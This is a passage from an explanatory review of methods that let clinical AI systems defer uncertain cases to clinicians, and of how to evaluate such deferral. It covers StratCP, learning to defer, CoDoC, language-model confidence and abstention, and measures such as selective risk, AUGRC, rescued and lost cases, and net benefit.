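Errors may accumulate among the patients for whom the AI gives an answer. Zitnik Lab's *Act or Defer* presents StratCP, a method that addresses this by limiting the false discovery rate, the expected share of wrong calls among the patients selected for action. A clinic might set the limit at 5% for calls that a tumour carries an IDH mutation, a genetic change that matters for diagnosing brain tumours.

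In a simplified example, the clinic has 999 past patients with known results and 100 new ones, and wants to know whether it can act on the ten new patients with the highest scores. It takes the lowest score among the ten and finds that three past patients scored at least that high but did not have the mutation. As a precaution, it adds one to both counts, which gives 4 in 1,000, or 0.4%. Among the 100 new patients, it therefore expects about 0.4 false calls at or above this score. That is 4% of the ten selected patients, which is within the 5% limit. The clinic then tries 11 patients, 12 and so on, and selects the largest number that stays within the limit. Statisticians call the 0.4% a conformal p-value and the search the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. *SAFER* (2025) applies both to treatment recommendations.

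StratCP defers everyone else and gives the clinician a list of candidate diagnoses for each deferred patient. These patients are harder to diagnose than average, so a cutoff based on all past patients would leave the correct diagnosis off the list too often. StratCP instead recalculates the cutoff from past patients it would also have deferred. The lists then include the correct diagnosis for, say, 95% of deferred patients.

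In tests on past cases, StratCP stayed within its error limit, while ordinary conformal prediction sometimes exceeded it. For IDH mutations, 4.6% of StratCP's calls were wrong, compared with 9.6% for patients selected by the ordinary method. For eye disease, with 39 possible diagnoses, both methods kept errors under 5%, but StratCP let the AI answer for more patients, about 119 on average compared with about 98.

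The limit is an average over many batches of patients, so the error rate in a single week can exceed it. It covers only the calls the clinic chose to control, so a 5% cap on false "mutation" calls doesn't limit how many mutations the system misses. It also depends on new patients resembling past ones. And a clinic could meet the limit by deferring almost everyone.

### Learning to defer

Every method so far looks only at the AI. Madras and colleagues train it to minimize the total-harm sum, which includes the clinician's mistakes. Each past patient adds:

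**Loss = (1 − s) × AI's loss + s × (clinician's loss + cost of deferring)**

The switch s is 1 if the system defers to a clinician and 0 if it answers. Training adjusts the diagnoses and the switch together, so the AI can concentrate on patients whom clinicians find hard and neglect those it will pass on. The clinician may also know things that the AI doesn't, such as how the patient looks. The developer needs records of what clinicians decided, and Madras and colleagues think these could come from many clinicians instead of the particular one who will receive the cases. The researchers had trouble getting real decisions, so they tested the method on partly simulated decision-makers.

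This loss is awkward to minimize directly, because the switch jumps between 0 and 1 and training works by small adjustments. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, found a smooth substitute. They treat "defer" as one more answer alongside the diagnoses. In its basic form, the substitute rewards the AI for putting probability on the true diagnosis, and also for putting probability on "defer" whenever the expert got that patient right:

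**Loss = −log p(true diagnosis) − [1 if the expert was right, otherwise 0] × log p(defer)**

Suppose that among patients like the wheezing man, 70% have asthma and 30% have something else, and experts are right 80% of the time. The loss is lowest when the model gives "asthma", "something else" and "defer" probabilities in the proportions 70 to 30 to 80, or about 39%, 17% and 44%. "Defer" gets the highest probability because 80% is more than 70%. If experts were right only 60% of the time, "asthma" would get the highest. When deferring carries no penalty, this is the same as sending each case to whoever is more likely to be right. Mozannar and Sontag call the loss consistent, meaning that minimizing it leads to the best rule given enough data and a flexible enough model.

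The theory is weaker for real models, which have limited flexibility. *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) points out that these early losses can miss a perfect division of labour even when the model can represent one. Later work fixes this in some settings and extends the method to choosing among several experts. The practical weakness for hospitals is probably the data, since few have thousands of cases with both a clinician's independent opinion and a reliable final diagnosis.

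Liu and colleagues faced the same shortage. They combined learning to defer with the 50-network ensembles described above. A second network takes all 50 predictions and two measures of their uncertainty as input, then either gives a diagnosis or defers. For pleural effusion, it reached an F1 of 0.96 while deferring 36% of patients. Learning to defer without the uncertainty measures had to defer 69% to reach the same score. The combined method worked even though the 50 networks never disagreed about the diagnosis, because their predicted probabilities still differed.

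This gain in coverage doesn't show that patients would come to less harm. The 0.96 describes only the patients the system answered. Liu and colleagues had no expert readings, so they gave every deferral the same penalty and computed their overall score as if experts were right about every deferred patient. Both versions were right on about 96% of the patients they answered. Per hundred patients, the new version answers 33 more and, at a 4% error rate, gets about 1.3 of them wrong. It reduces total error only if clinicians would have erred on more than 4% of those extra patients, which the study couldn't measure. Liu and colleagues also removed patients from the larger group to balance the sick and the healthy, so F1 would change in a clinic where the condition is rarer.

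### CoDoC: learning from past decisions

CoDoC (Complementarity-Driven Deferral to Clinical Workflow) does take clinicians' errors into account. Google researchers designed it for the common situation in which a hospital has bought an AI that it can't retrain or inspect. Dvijotham and Cemgil (2023), in *Developing reliable AI tools for healthcare*, explain that for each past case it needs the AI's score between 0 and 1, the clinician's reading, and whether the disease was actually present, and that it doesn't use the images.

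From these records, CoDoC estimates how accurate the AI and the clinicians were at each level of the AI's score, and defers at the levels where clinicians did better. Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues (2022), in *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral*, call the difference the advantage function. In words, it is:

**Advantage of deferring = λ × (change in sensitivity) + (1 − λ) × (change in specificity)**

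Sensitivity is the share of sick patients the test correctly identifies, and specificity is the share of healthy patients it correctly identifies. The hospital chooses a weight λ, between 0 and 1, to set how much each matters.

In an invented set of 10,000 past screens, 100 are from women with cancer. A band of scores just above the AI's cutoff contains 10 women with cancer and 490 without. The AI flags all 500. Clinicians who read the same scans flagged 8 of the 10 and 40 of the 490. Deferring this band to clinicians would therefore miss two more cancers, a loss of 2 points of sensitivity, and spare 450 women a recall, a gain of about 4.5 points of specificity. At λ = 0.5 the gain outweighs the loss, so CoDoC defers. At λ = 0.8 the loss outweighs the gain, so the AI decides.

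Setting λ to 0.5 gives the two percentages equal weight. Because there are 99 healthy women here for every woman with cancer, this counts one missed cancer as much as 99 needless recalls. A hospital that has already decided how to weight the two errors has to convert those weights before it sets λ.

The raw counts in each band are noisy when the records contain few cancers, so CoDoC smooths them across neighbouring scores before comparing them. In the large UK breast-screening dataset, smoothing made almost no difference compared with simply searching for the best thresholds. In a US dataset with only 26 cancers available for tuning, smoothing gave better results on new cases.

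The UK test used old mammograms from 25,856 women, 414 of whom had a cancer confirmed by biopsy within 39 months. In the simulation, CoDoC let the AI decide some cases and passed the rest to the usual two readers, with a third opinion if necessary. Compared with double reading of every scan, sensitivity stayed about the same and specificity rose from 96.1% to 96.9%, or about eight fewer false alarms per thousand women without cancer. Human readings fell from 2.1 to 0.7 per woman. For the version published in *Nature Medicine* in 2023, Dvijotham and Cemgil report 25% fewer false positives and two-thirds fewer cases for clinicians to read.

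These results are retrospective. For each deferred scan, the researchers looked up what the readers had decided years earlier, when no AI was involved, so the simulation can't show whether deferral affects the readers. Dvijotham and Cemgil describe the research as purely theoretical and say that providers still need to learn how clinicians interact with such a system.

The results for tuberculosis are perhaps more useful to a buyer. Dvijotham and colleagues tested CoDoC with five commercial AI products on chest X-rays from 23,954 people at screening centres in Dhaka, Bangladesh. Specificity rose by 1.7 to 5 percentage points for three of the products, at similar sensitivity. The other two didn't improve.

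To find out whether CoDoC or the two AI products limited the benefit of deferral, the researchers gave CoDoC an unfair advantage. They tuned it directly on the test patients and let it defer in up to ten separate ranges of scores. Even then, deferral barely improved results for the two products, which were already much better than the radiologists, so no method based on the AI's score alone could have helped much. Any hospital with a few hundred past cases can run the same check before it pays for a deferral system. If a system tuned on the test cases themselves barely improves on the AI, deferral isn't worth buying.

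Elsewhere, clinicians and AI do complement each other. *CT-based artificial intelligence system complementing deep learning model and radiologist* found that radiologists were better at recognizing cirrhosis, while the AI was better at recognizing the early stages of liver scarring. A system that chose between them needed 73.7% to 92.0% fewer radiologist assessments.

### Confidence signals in language models

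Language models are harder to fit into these schemes because they produce text, whereas a classifier produces a list of diagnoses with probabilities. A developer first has to extract some measure of confidence. The easiest way is to ask the model how sure it is. Another is to use the probabilities the model gave to the tokens (words or parts of words) in its answer. *OmniMed-Jev*, which reviews medical studies from 2025 and 2026, concludes that neither method predicts well whether the answer is right.

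Part of the problem is that a token's probability depends on wording. "Asthma", "an asthma attack" and "acute bronchial asthma" are the same diagnosis, but the probability is split among them. The review also attributes the problem to the later stages of training, which make models more accurate and helpful but inflate their confidence.

Asking the model the same question several times avoids the wording problem. If nine of ten answers mean "asthma", the developer counts 90% agreement, however the model phrased them. A version called semantic entropy groups the answers by meaning and then applies the entropy formula used for ensembles. Repetition reveals answers that change from one attempt to the next, but like an ensemble it can't detect a consistent error, because a model that has learned something false will repeat it every time. It also multiplies the computation needed for every question.

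Developers with access to a model's internals can use the numbers it computes on the way to an answer. Some train a small add-on, called a probe, to predict from these numbers whether the answer will be wrong. *OmniMed-Jev* instead replaces the written answer. The model receives a fixed list of options, and an added component uses the model's internal state at each option to assign that option a probability. Compared with the same model trained to answer in text, this version had similar accuracy, and the mismatch between stated probability and observed frequency was 9 to 126 times smaller in three of four kinds of task. The text version did better at counting blood cells.

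That is an impressive improvement, but the method needs a closed list of answers, and the new version also received more detailed training signals, which may account for some of the gain. Internal signals can also mislead. A probe may learn which kinds of question are difficult without learning whether the model has read a particular scan correctly. An easy test is to replace the scan with a blank image. If the probe's confidence hardly changes, it isn't responding to the scan.

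The remaining option is to give the model an explicit option to abstain. In *Knowing When to Abstain*, Machcha, Yerra and colleagues (2026) added options such as "I abstain" to multiple-choice questions from medical exams, and also made versions of the questions with essential facts removed. They measured uncertainty by applying conformal prediction to the probabilities of the answer options, which produces a list of candidate answers that is longer when the model is less certain. Accuracy was generally lower when the list was longer, so list length is a usable signal, though GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model, was an exception in some conditions.

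Offering the models a way to abstain reduced their certainty much more than deleting facts they needed. This is worrying because a clinician would want the opposite. Larger models, worked examples and step-by-step reasoning made little difference, and switching on the "thinking" mode of the Qwen models made them abstain slightly less. *OmniMed-Jev*'s review likewise finds that how well a model abstains is almost unrelated to its accuracy, so a hospital can't assume that a newer, more accurate model will also be better at abstaining.

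Machcha and colleagues then asked people to judge a sample of the questions with missing facts. The judges thought abstaining was right for 78% of them, but the models abstained on only 13% of that group. When a model did abstain, the judges agreed 71% of the time. Abstaining on questions picked at random would have been right about 78% of the time, so this result is not evidence that the models chose well, although Machcha and colleagues take it as a sign that models rarely abstain unnecessarily. The sample also looks very small, since the percentages fit 49 questions and seven abstentions.

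Limited access to a model can also restrict the choice of signal. Machcha and colleagues had to leave OpenAI's reasoning models out of this part of their study because the company doesn't release their token probabilities. A hospital that buys such a model can use only its stated confidence and its answers when asked the same question repeatedly, unless the vendor provides a better signal.

### Passing on a hint with the case

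In guided deferral, an AI system sends uncertain cases to a human along with what it has worked out. Clinicians usually learn only that the AI has no answer. Strong, Men and Noble (2025), in *Trustworthy and Practical AI for Healthcare*, built a guided deferral system that uses a language model to classify disorders from medical reports, and they report encouraging results from a pilot study. They also warn that standard measures of calibration can mislead when most patients don't have the disorder, and propose a measure that corrects for the imbalance.

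A hint could save the clinician time and point to a diagnosis that is easy to overlook, such as the allergic reaction in the wheezing man. But the system defers because its answer is unreliable, and a clinician prone to automation bias may follow a hint as readily as an answer, which would defeat the purpose of deferring. If the hint is a list of possible diagnoses, the clinician may also never consider one that the list omits.

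*Hybrid Decision Making via Conformal VLM-generated Guidance* (2026) uses a conformal method to decide which findings on a chest X-ray might be present, then has a vision-language model write guidance about them. The decision-maker reviews only those findings, so they cannot recover one that the first step wrongly ruled out. At the reported setting, the method aimed to keep such misses below 45%, a limit far too high for a clinic. The doctors in the experiment were simulated by two language models, GPT-4o-mini and Qwen. Simulated doctors can show that guidance contains useful information, but finding out whether a tired registrar reads it critically would require an experiment with real doctors.

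## Measuring whether the system holds back on the right cases

Whatever signal a system uses to hold back, it produces three kinds of result: positive, negative and no answer. The usual measures of a medical test allow for only the first two. How evaluators handle the unanswered cases can change the reported accuracy by 20 percentage points, even if the AI stays the same.

### The three-by-two table

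Take the 10,000 patients again, with the AI deferring the 2,000 ambiguous cases. Suppose that 1,000 of the 10,000 have cancer, which is far more than in real screening but keeps the numbers readable, and that 400 of those 1,000 are ambiguous. The AI's results could look like this:

| AI's result | Cancer | No cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | 560 | 260 |
| Negative | 40 | 7,140 |
| No answer | 400 | 1,600 |

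In *Missing values and inconclusive results in diagnostic studies*, Stahlmann, Reitsma and Zapf (2023) call this the six-cell matrix and want researchers to set it out before they choose an analysis. If the reference standard (the best available way to establish who has the disease) is also inconclusive for some patients, the matrix needs a third column.

Many researchers drop the bottom row. The AI then appears to find 560 of 600 cancers, a sensitivity of 93%, and to clear 7,140 of 7,400 healthy people, a specificity of 96%. But 1,000 people had cancer, and the AI correctly flagged only 560 of them. Dropping the row inflates accuracy because the AI withheld the answers it was most likely to get wrong. It would have been wrong about 25% of the deferred patients, compared with 3.75% of the others.

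The bottom row also shows that the system gave no answer for 40% of the people with cancer, compared with 18% of the people without it. The overall coverage figure of 80% does not show this difference.

The effect can be large in real studies. In *Diagnostic Accuracy of Coronary CT Angiography*, which tested a scan for narrowed heart arteries, 78 of 285 vessels were unreadable. Accuracy was 87% without those vessels and 66% with them. Even 66% is slightly too high. The share of negative results that were right stayed at 95%, which suggests the researchers counted every unreadable vessel as a positive, so the few that were narrowed counted as correct. If all 78 count as errors, accuracy is about 63%.

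The "intention to diagnose" rule counts every unanswered patient as an error, either a false negative if the patient has the disease or a false positive if not. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* (Pavlou, Kurtz and Song, 2021) recommends the rule to guard against inflated figures. In the cancer table, it gives a sensitivity of 56% and a specificity of 79%. *A trivariate meta-analysis of diagnostic studies accounting for prevalence and non-evaluable subjects* (Ma, Suri and Chu, 2014) compared the approaches on 26 studies of the heart scan. Dropping the unreadable results gave a sensitivity of 98.0% and a specificity of 87.4%, while intention to diagnose gave 91.7% and 76.2%.

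Readers often can't tell which approach a study took. Under the STARD reporting guideline, as explained in EQUATOR Network's *15. Indeterminate results*, studies should report how many results were indeterminate, why, and how the analysis handled them. *Has the STARD statement improved the quality of reporting* checked 114 accuracy studies in a radiology journal. Fewer than 20% explained how they handled indeterminate results, and fewer than 20% included the table of test results against true disease status.

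### When intention to diagnose is too harsh

Sometimes a test gives no usable result for reasons unrelated to how well it works, as when a laboratory contaminates a urine sample. Ma and colleagues simulated a test with a true sensitivity of 70% and specificity of 90%, then removed a tenth of the results at random. Excluding the missing results from the analysis gave almost exactly the true figures. Intention to diagnose understated both figures by about 12%, so a sensitivity of 70% looked like 61%.

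Dropping the missing results is safe only if, among people with the disease, the test would have been right as often on the missing cases as on the rest, and likewise among people without it. This can be true when a scanner fails, but not when an AI defers because it is unsure, since the developer built it to withhold the answers most likely to be wrong. Ma and colleagues' defence of dropping results therefore doesn't extend to most deferring systems. Even when the condition holds, dropping results distorts the predictive values (the shares of positive and negative results that are right) if the test fails at different rates in people with and without the disease.

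For this reason, the "no answer" row should not mix unusable inputs with uncertain readings. Stahlmann and colleagues describe a proposal to put uninterpretable results in a separate table and keep intermediate ones, where the test worked but the result fell between positive and negative, in the main table. For an AI, the separate table would hold cases such as ungradable photographs from retinal screening. A clinic can often retake a bad photograph, but repeating the test rarely helps when the AI couldn't decide from a good one.

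Intention to diagnose is also too harsh on a deferring system, because someone else takes over the case. In the example, clinicians decide 1,600 of the 2,000 deferred cases correctly, but the rule counts all 2,000 as errors. Kompa and colleagues describe a training penalty for abstaining, and the rule in effect sets it at 1, the same as for a wrong answer. A developer judged this way would do best to make the AI guess every time. Dropping the unanswered cases is too lenient, because it sets the penalty at zero.

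A better approach is to count each deferred patient under the decision they eventually got. If the 700 wrong decisions under this policy consist of 160 missed cancers and 540 needless recalls, as in the earlier example, the AI and the clinicians together find 84% of cancers and clear 94% of healthy people. The system's sensitivity is therefore 93%, 56% or 84%, depending on how an evaluator treats the bottom row, but only 84% describes what happens to patients. That is lower than the 90% the AI would have reached by deciding every case itself.

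Intention to diagnose is still the right rule when nobody takes over the cases the system declines. If a chatbot tells a woman with chest pain that it can't assess her, and she has no doctor to call, the system has failed her no matter why it abstained. The rule also suits a buyer who wants to know what the AI can do without help.

### Selective risk, generalised risk and their curves

Machine-learning researchers usually score deferring systems by their errors on the answered cases. They divide these errors by one of two totals:

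**Selective risk = AI errors on answered cases ÷ answered cases**

**Generalised risk = AI errors on answered cases ÷ all cases**

When the AI defers the 2,000 ambiguous cases, it makes 300 errors on 8,000 answers. Its selective risk is 3.75%, which is useful to a patient who has received an answer and wants to know how likely it is to be wrong. Its generalised risk is 3%, which is the chance that any incoming patient, including those whose cases it defers, will get a wrong answer from the AI.

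The risk-coverage curve plots selective risk against coverage as the confidence threshold moves. *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve* (2024) describes it as a common way to assess systems that can abstain. *ClinNet* (2026), which presents a system for grading knee arthritis, reports that accuracy on the remaining knees rises steadily as the system rejects uncertain ones, and calls this a "safety valve". This shows that the system is more uncertain when it is more likely to be wrong, but not that anyone grades the rejected knees better than the system would.

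Researchers can compare systems without fixing a threshold by using the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC). This is the average selective risk as coverage goes from 0 to 100%, so lower is better. Suppose the AI in the example can tell ambiguous cases from clear ones but can't rank cases within either group. Its selective risk stays at 3.75% until it has answered all the clear cases, at 80% coverage, and then climbs to 8% at full coverage. Its AURC is 4.2%. An AI that deferred cases in random order would have a selective risk of 8% at every coverage, so its AURC would also be 8%.

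AURC is the most common summary of this kind, but Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, show that it can favour the worse of two systems. An invented test on 20 patients illustrates the problem:

- System A is wrong about two patients, the one it is most confident about and the one it is least confident about.
- System B is wrong about three patients, who come 9th, 10th and 11th in its order of confidence.

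System A makes fewer errors than System B and ranks them slightly better. A's right answers have higher confidence than its wrong ones in 50% of possible pairs, compared with 47% for B. Yet B has the better AURC, at 0.12 compared with 0.18 for A. A's selective risk is 100% if it answers only for the patient it is surest about, 50% if it answers for the top two, and 33% for the top three. These tiny coverages, which no clinic would use, account for most of A's AURC.

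Traub and colleagues propose averaging generalised risk instead. They call the result AUGRC, the area under the generalised risk-coverage curve. Because the denominator is always the full set of patients, one confident error can't dominate. A scores 0.053 and B scores 0.083, so the more accurate system now wins. The area also has a simple formula:

**AUGRC = (1 − R) × accuracy × error rate + ½ × (error rate)²**

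R is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. In the 10,000-patient example, R is 0.73, accuracy is 92% and the error rate is 8%, which gives an AUGRC of 2.3%. Random confidence scores, with an R of 0.5, would give an AUGRC of 4%. A perfect ranking, with every wrong answer below every right one, would give 0.3%. The AI's confidence scores therefore achieve a little under half of the possible improvement over chance.

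When Traub and colleagues ranked 13 ways of measuring confidence on six image datasets, switching from AURC to AUGRC changed the top three on five of them. In one comparison on everyday photographs, AURC gave a better score to the method with lower accuracy and worse confidence ranking, because the other method had made a few very confident errors on photographs that were ambiguous or mislabelled. Medical datasets contain wrong labels too, so AURC may penalise an AI for being right when the record is wrong.

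AUGRC alone isn't enough for a hospital to choose a system either. A hospital that plans to automate only the 40% of cases where the system is most confident would prefer System B, which makes no errors on those cases, while System A is wrong about one patient in eight. Traub and colleagues intend AUGRC for comparing methods and suggest restricting the area to a narrower range when some coverages are irrelevant.

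None of these measures includes the clinician's errors, which leads to a trap:

| Policy | Selective risk | Generalised risk | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer everyone | 8% | 8% | 8% |
| Defer 2,000 at random | 8% | 6.4% | 8% |
| Defer the 2,000 ambiguous | 3.75% | 3% | 7% |
| Defer the 2,000 ambiguous and 4,000 clear | 3.75% | 1.5% | 7.5% |

If the AI defers 6,000 patients instead of 2,000, total error rises from 7% to 7.5%, because clinicians do worse than the AI on clear cases. But its selective risk doesn't change and its generalised risk halves, so anyone who saw only those two columns would choose to defer more. AURC and AUGRC can't show the rise in total error either. Their areas are identical for both policies, which use the same AI with the same confidence scores and differ only in the threshold.

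### Comparing with random deferral

An evaluator can compare the system with a random-deferral control, which defers equally often but picks its cases by chance. This separates the effect of choosing the right cases from the effect of deferring more often. With stored data, the evaluator can do this without new patients by drawing the same number of cases at random many times and averaging the results.

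The AI picks which cases to defer far better than chance. It would have been wrong on 25% of the 2,000 ambiguous cases it defers, compared with 8% of cases deferred at random. Its deferrals catch 500 of its 800 errors, or 62.5%, while random deferrals catch 20%.

The random control has to use the same deferral rate as the system. Deferring 6,000 cases catches 81% of the AI's errors, up from 62.5%, but random deferral of 6,000 cases would catch 60%. The advantage over chance therefore falls from about 42 percentage points to 21. If a vendor compares its own catch rate at 60% deferral with a rival's at 20%, the difference mostly reflects the deferral rates.

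Refusals by language models need to be measured the same way. *Small Agent Group is the Future of Digital Health* (2026) compares single models with groups of AI agents that challenge each other's reasoning. It plots the share of harmful requests that each system correctly refuses against the share of safe requests that it refuses by mistake. At the same rate of mistaken refusals, the groups refused more of the harmful requests. This is good evidence that they were better at telling harmful requests from safe ones, which a refusal rate alone could not have shown.

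Almost any confidence signal selects cases to defer better than chance, and a crude rule, such as deferring every scan from the oldest machine, might too. A developer who has built an elaborate deferral method should therefore also compare it with the simplest rule the hospital could use instead, with both deferring the same share of cases.

The control has a more serious limitation when evaluators apply it only to the AI's errors. At the break-even point, where clinicians err on 25% of the ambiguous cases and patients gain nothing, the AI would still catch 62.5% of its own errors.

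### Rescued and lost cases

Deferring a case rescues it if the AI would have been wrong and the clinician is right, and loses it if the AI would have been right and the clinician is wrong. Deferring any other case doesn't change whether the final decision is right, because the AI and the clinician would both be right or both be wrong.

Suppose that within each group, ambiguous and clear, clinicians are equally likely to err whether the AI is right or wrong. Of the 500 ambiguous cases that the AI gets wrong, clinicians get 80% right, correcting 400 errors. Of the 1,500 that it gets right, they get 20% wrong, introducing 300 errors. The net gain is 100 correct decisions, which accounts for the fall in total errors from 800 to 700.

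| Policy | AI errors caught | Rescued | Lost | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defer 2,000 at random | 20% | 137 | 137 | 0 |
| Defer the 2,000 ambiguous | 62.5% | 400 | 300 | 100 |
| Defer 6,000 at random | 60% | 411 | 411 | 0 |
| Defer the 2,000 ambiguous and 4,000 clear | 81% | about 543 | about 493 | 50 |

Reporting only rescued cases would be as misleading as reporting only the AI's errors. Deferring 6,000 patients instead of 2,000 would rescue about 143 more, giving a vendor many true stories about mistakes that doctors caught. But doctors would also misdiagnose about 193 more patients whom the AI would have diagnosed correctly. Those patients are hard to notice because nobody sees the answer that the AI withheld.

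The assumption about independent errors affects the gross counts but not the net gain, which is the AI's errors on the deferred cases minus the clinicians' errors on them. If all 400 clinician errors fell on cases that the AI also got wrong, deferral would rescue 100 patients and lose none. If none of them did, it would rescue 500 and lose 400. The net gain is 100 in both cases, but in the second, deferral harms 400 patients whom the AI would have diagnosed correctly. A hospital that could tell those patients apart from the 500 rescued would have far more to gain.

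Evaluators should also split the net gain by kind of error. In the cancer example, the net gain of 100 combines 160 fewer needless recalls with 60 more missed cancers.

A small test can easily miss a gain of this size. The 95% margin of error on the net gain is roughly twice the square root of the total number of rescued and lost cases. With 400 rescued and 300 lost, the margin is about 53, so the gain of 100 is clearly above zero. In a test one-tenth the size, the gain would be 10 with a margin of about 17, and the hospital could not tell whether deferral had helped.

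Counting rescued and lost cases requires the system to store the answer it withheld and keep it hidden from the clinician. The clinician must also know, when deciding the case, that the AI deferred it, which was impossible in CoDoC's retrospective tests.

### Adding weights: net benefit

Weighting errors by how bad they are can change the verdict on a real system too. *Risk-Calibrated Learning* (2026) describes a way to train an AI to avoid the most dangerous mistakes, without any deferral. On a set of skin images, dangerous misses fell from 121 to 56 and false alarms rose from 176 to 252. Total errors rose from 297 to 308, so the new AI looks slightly worse if every error counts equally. The new AI is better if a miss is at least 1.2 times as bad as a false alarm, which hardly anyone would dispute. The paper goes too far in calling the cost of a second look "merely financial", because some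 second looks are biopsies.

Net benefit turns such a comparison into a single number. It counts the cancers found and subtracts the false alarms, after converting them into the same unit. The usual version has no term for deferral, but adding one is straightforward:

**Net benefit = (cancers found − w × needless recalls − d × deferrals) ÷ all patients**

Here w is the harm of one needless recall as a fraction of the harm of one missed cancer, and d is the harm of one deferral on the same scale. Cancers and recalls are counted from the final decisions, whoever made them. If a missed cancer is as bad as ten needless recalls, w is 0.1. A system that answers for every patient finds 900 cancers with 700 needless recalls, so its net benefit is equivalent to finding 830 cancers per 10,000 patients. A system that defers the ambiguous cases finds 840 cancers with 540 needless recalls, for a net benefit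 of 786 before counting the harm of deferral. If each deferral is one-twentieth as bad as a needless recall, d is 0.005, and 2,000 deferrals lower the net benefit by 10, to 776.

The usual practice is to plot net benefit over a range of weights, a method called decision-curve analysis. For a payer who considers a missed cancer only twice as bad as a recall, answering everyone scores 550 and deferral scores 570. But with the same penalty of one-twentieth of a recall per deferral, deferral scores 520, which is worse than answering everyone.

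### The gray zone study

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Defining operational safety in clinical artificial intelligence systems*, ask how many cases an AI could handle alone if its answers had to meet a fixed standard. Their method, Safety-Aware Receiver Operating Characteristic (SA-ROC), extends the ROC curve, which plots the share of sick people a test catches against the share of healthy people it wrongly flags.

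The user sets two targets, such as "95% of positive results must be right" and "99% of negative results must be right". The method then searches the AI's scores on past cases for an upper cutoff above which positive results meet their target, and a lower cutoff below which negative results meet theirs. The AI may act alone on cases above the upper cutoff and clear patients below the lower one. Cases in between fall in the gray zone and go to a human.

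Kim and colleagues applied this to the two FDA-cleared products mentioned earlier, using 1,000 mammograms, of which 400 showed cancer. The usual summary of a ROC curve is the area under it (AUC), the chance that a randomly chosen scan with cancer scores higher than a randomly chosen healthy scan. The first product's AUC was 0.928 and the second's was 0.882. But when the researchers allowed no missed cancers, the first product could clear only 167 people and the second 290.

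The two results are compatible because, under the strictest rule, the AI can clear only people who score below the lowest-scoring cancer in the data. If it gives just one cancer a very low score, it can clear hardly anyone, but that one cancer out of 400 can lower the AUC by at most 0.0025. AUC is therefore a poor guide for automating the easiest negatives.

Neither product missed a cancer among the people it cleared. The first product, which Mass General Research Institute described as "less safe", was less safe to automate in the sense that it could clear fewer people at that standard. At targets below 95%, it had the advantage and its gray zone shrank faster.

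The zero misses are also weaker evidence than they look, because Kim and colleagues chose the cutoffs and counted the misses on the same 1,000 scans. The strictest setting was therefore bound to miss none. With 400 cancers in the sample, a cutoff chosen this way could miss up to about 0.75% of future cancers. The researchers acknowledge that cutoffs at the extremes rest on few cases and may be unstable.

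The targets also would not carry over to ordinary screening. Cancer was present in 40% of these scans, compared with 1.6% of the women in the UK data used to test CoDoC. If the AI's scores for cancers and for healthy scans were distributed the same way in both groups, a positive zone that was right 95% of the time in the test would be right only about 32% of the time in the UK group. A hospital therefore has to set the cutoffs using data from patients like its own.

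Kim and colleagues' most important finding for deferral is that radiologists, like the AI, struggled with gray-zone cases. They take this as confirmation that these cases need human review, but it could equally mean that deferral would rescue few patients. Only a count of rescued and lost cases can settle which interpretation is right.

They also found that radiologists were least accurate on the scans that the AI cleared most confidently, because they raised many false alarms on them. This suggests that letting the AI clear these scans could prevent needless recalls. However, the comparison is biased in the AI's favor, because the researchers set the strictest zone so that the AI would be right about every scan in it.

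SA-ROC can also choose the cutoffs by maximising a sum of values, with one value each for a true positive, a true negative, a false positive, a false negative and a deferral. Every deferral gets the same value, whether or not the clinician then finds the cancer. When Kim and colleagues made a missed cancer unacceptable, the best policy by this formula cleared nobody and sent everyone except the most certain positives to a human, because the formula included a heavy penalty for cancers missed by the AI and none for cancers missed by a radiologist.

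*The Fuzzy ROC* (2019) describes an earlier method that instead caps the gray zone, for example at 20% of cases. It found that a gray zone has little or no advantage when the scores of sick and healthy people barely overlap, and that only a narrow range of cutoffs used the full 20%. Its "oracle" version moves every gray-zone case to the correct side, which gives a useful upper limit on what deferral could achieve. A hospital would reach that limit only if its clinicians made no mistakes on the deferred cases.

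### What a study should report

A buyer could recompute nearly all these measures from a spreadsheet with one row per patient. Each row needs the AI's answer (including a withheld one), its confidence, whether it deferred, the clinician's decision, the true diagnosis and the time to a final decision. If privacy rules prevent a vendor from sharing that, the study should report at least:

- the three-by-two table, with unusable inputs counted separately from uncertain cases
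- coverage among people with and without the disease, and in each patient group that the hospital cares about
- selective risk at the threshold that the hospital will use, measured on patients who played no part in choosing it
- missed disease and false alarms over all patients, whoever made the final decision, next to the same figures for the AI alone and clinicians alone
- the results of random deferral at the same rate
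- rescued and lost cases, split into missed disease and false alarms, with a margin of error
- net benefit over a range of weights, with a charge for each deferral
- the extra waiting time and clinician hours that deferral caused
- who decided the deferred cases, and whether they knew that the AI had held back

An AI that manages a patient over several days can make dangerous decisions and still reach the right diagnosis. *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route* (2026) examined the decisions that AI systems made during simulated hospital stays. Among the stays that ended with an acceptable diagnosis, 55.2% included a potentially unsafe decision, and the systems ranked differently on safety than on final diagnosis. Studies of such systems should therefore report harm per decision as well as per patient, and should count a deferral that came too late as an error even if the clinician then got the diagnosis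 right.

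## Testing language models on questions they should not answer

Counting rescued and lost cases requires clinicians, and most tests of language models don't involve any. Instead, researchers write questions they think a model should not answer and count how often it answers anyway.

Suppose the wheezing man has asthma. A researcher can leave his record intact but remove asthma from the list of possible diagnoses, so that every remaining option is wrong. She can instead keep the list and delete facts from his record until it fits asthma and a severe allergic reaction equally well. Or she can ask for something unsafe, such as a note sending him home without an examination. The model should refuse this request even if it has all the information it needs.

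Each of these tests also needs a set of questions that the model should answer. A model that refuses everything gets a perfect score on the unanswerable questions, so only the answerable ones can show whether a model defers too often. The two sets should look alike, because otherwise a model could do well just by recognising what the unanswerable questions look like.

### Exam questions with the right answer removed

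In *Quantifying and Mitigating Premature Closure in Frontier LLMs*, Handler, Bedi and Shah (2026) tested five models: Claude Opus 4.7, DeepSeek R1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Grok 3. They took 500 questions from MedQA, a collection based on US medical licensing exams, removed the correct option from half of them and shuffled the two halves together. They did the same with 490 questions from AfriMed-QA, which draws on medical schools across Africa. The models could pick an option or abstain, and the researchers didn't tell them that some questions had no correct option.

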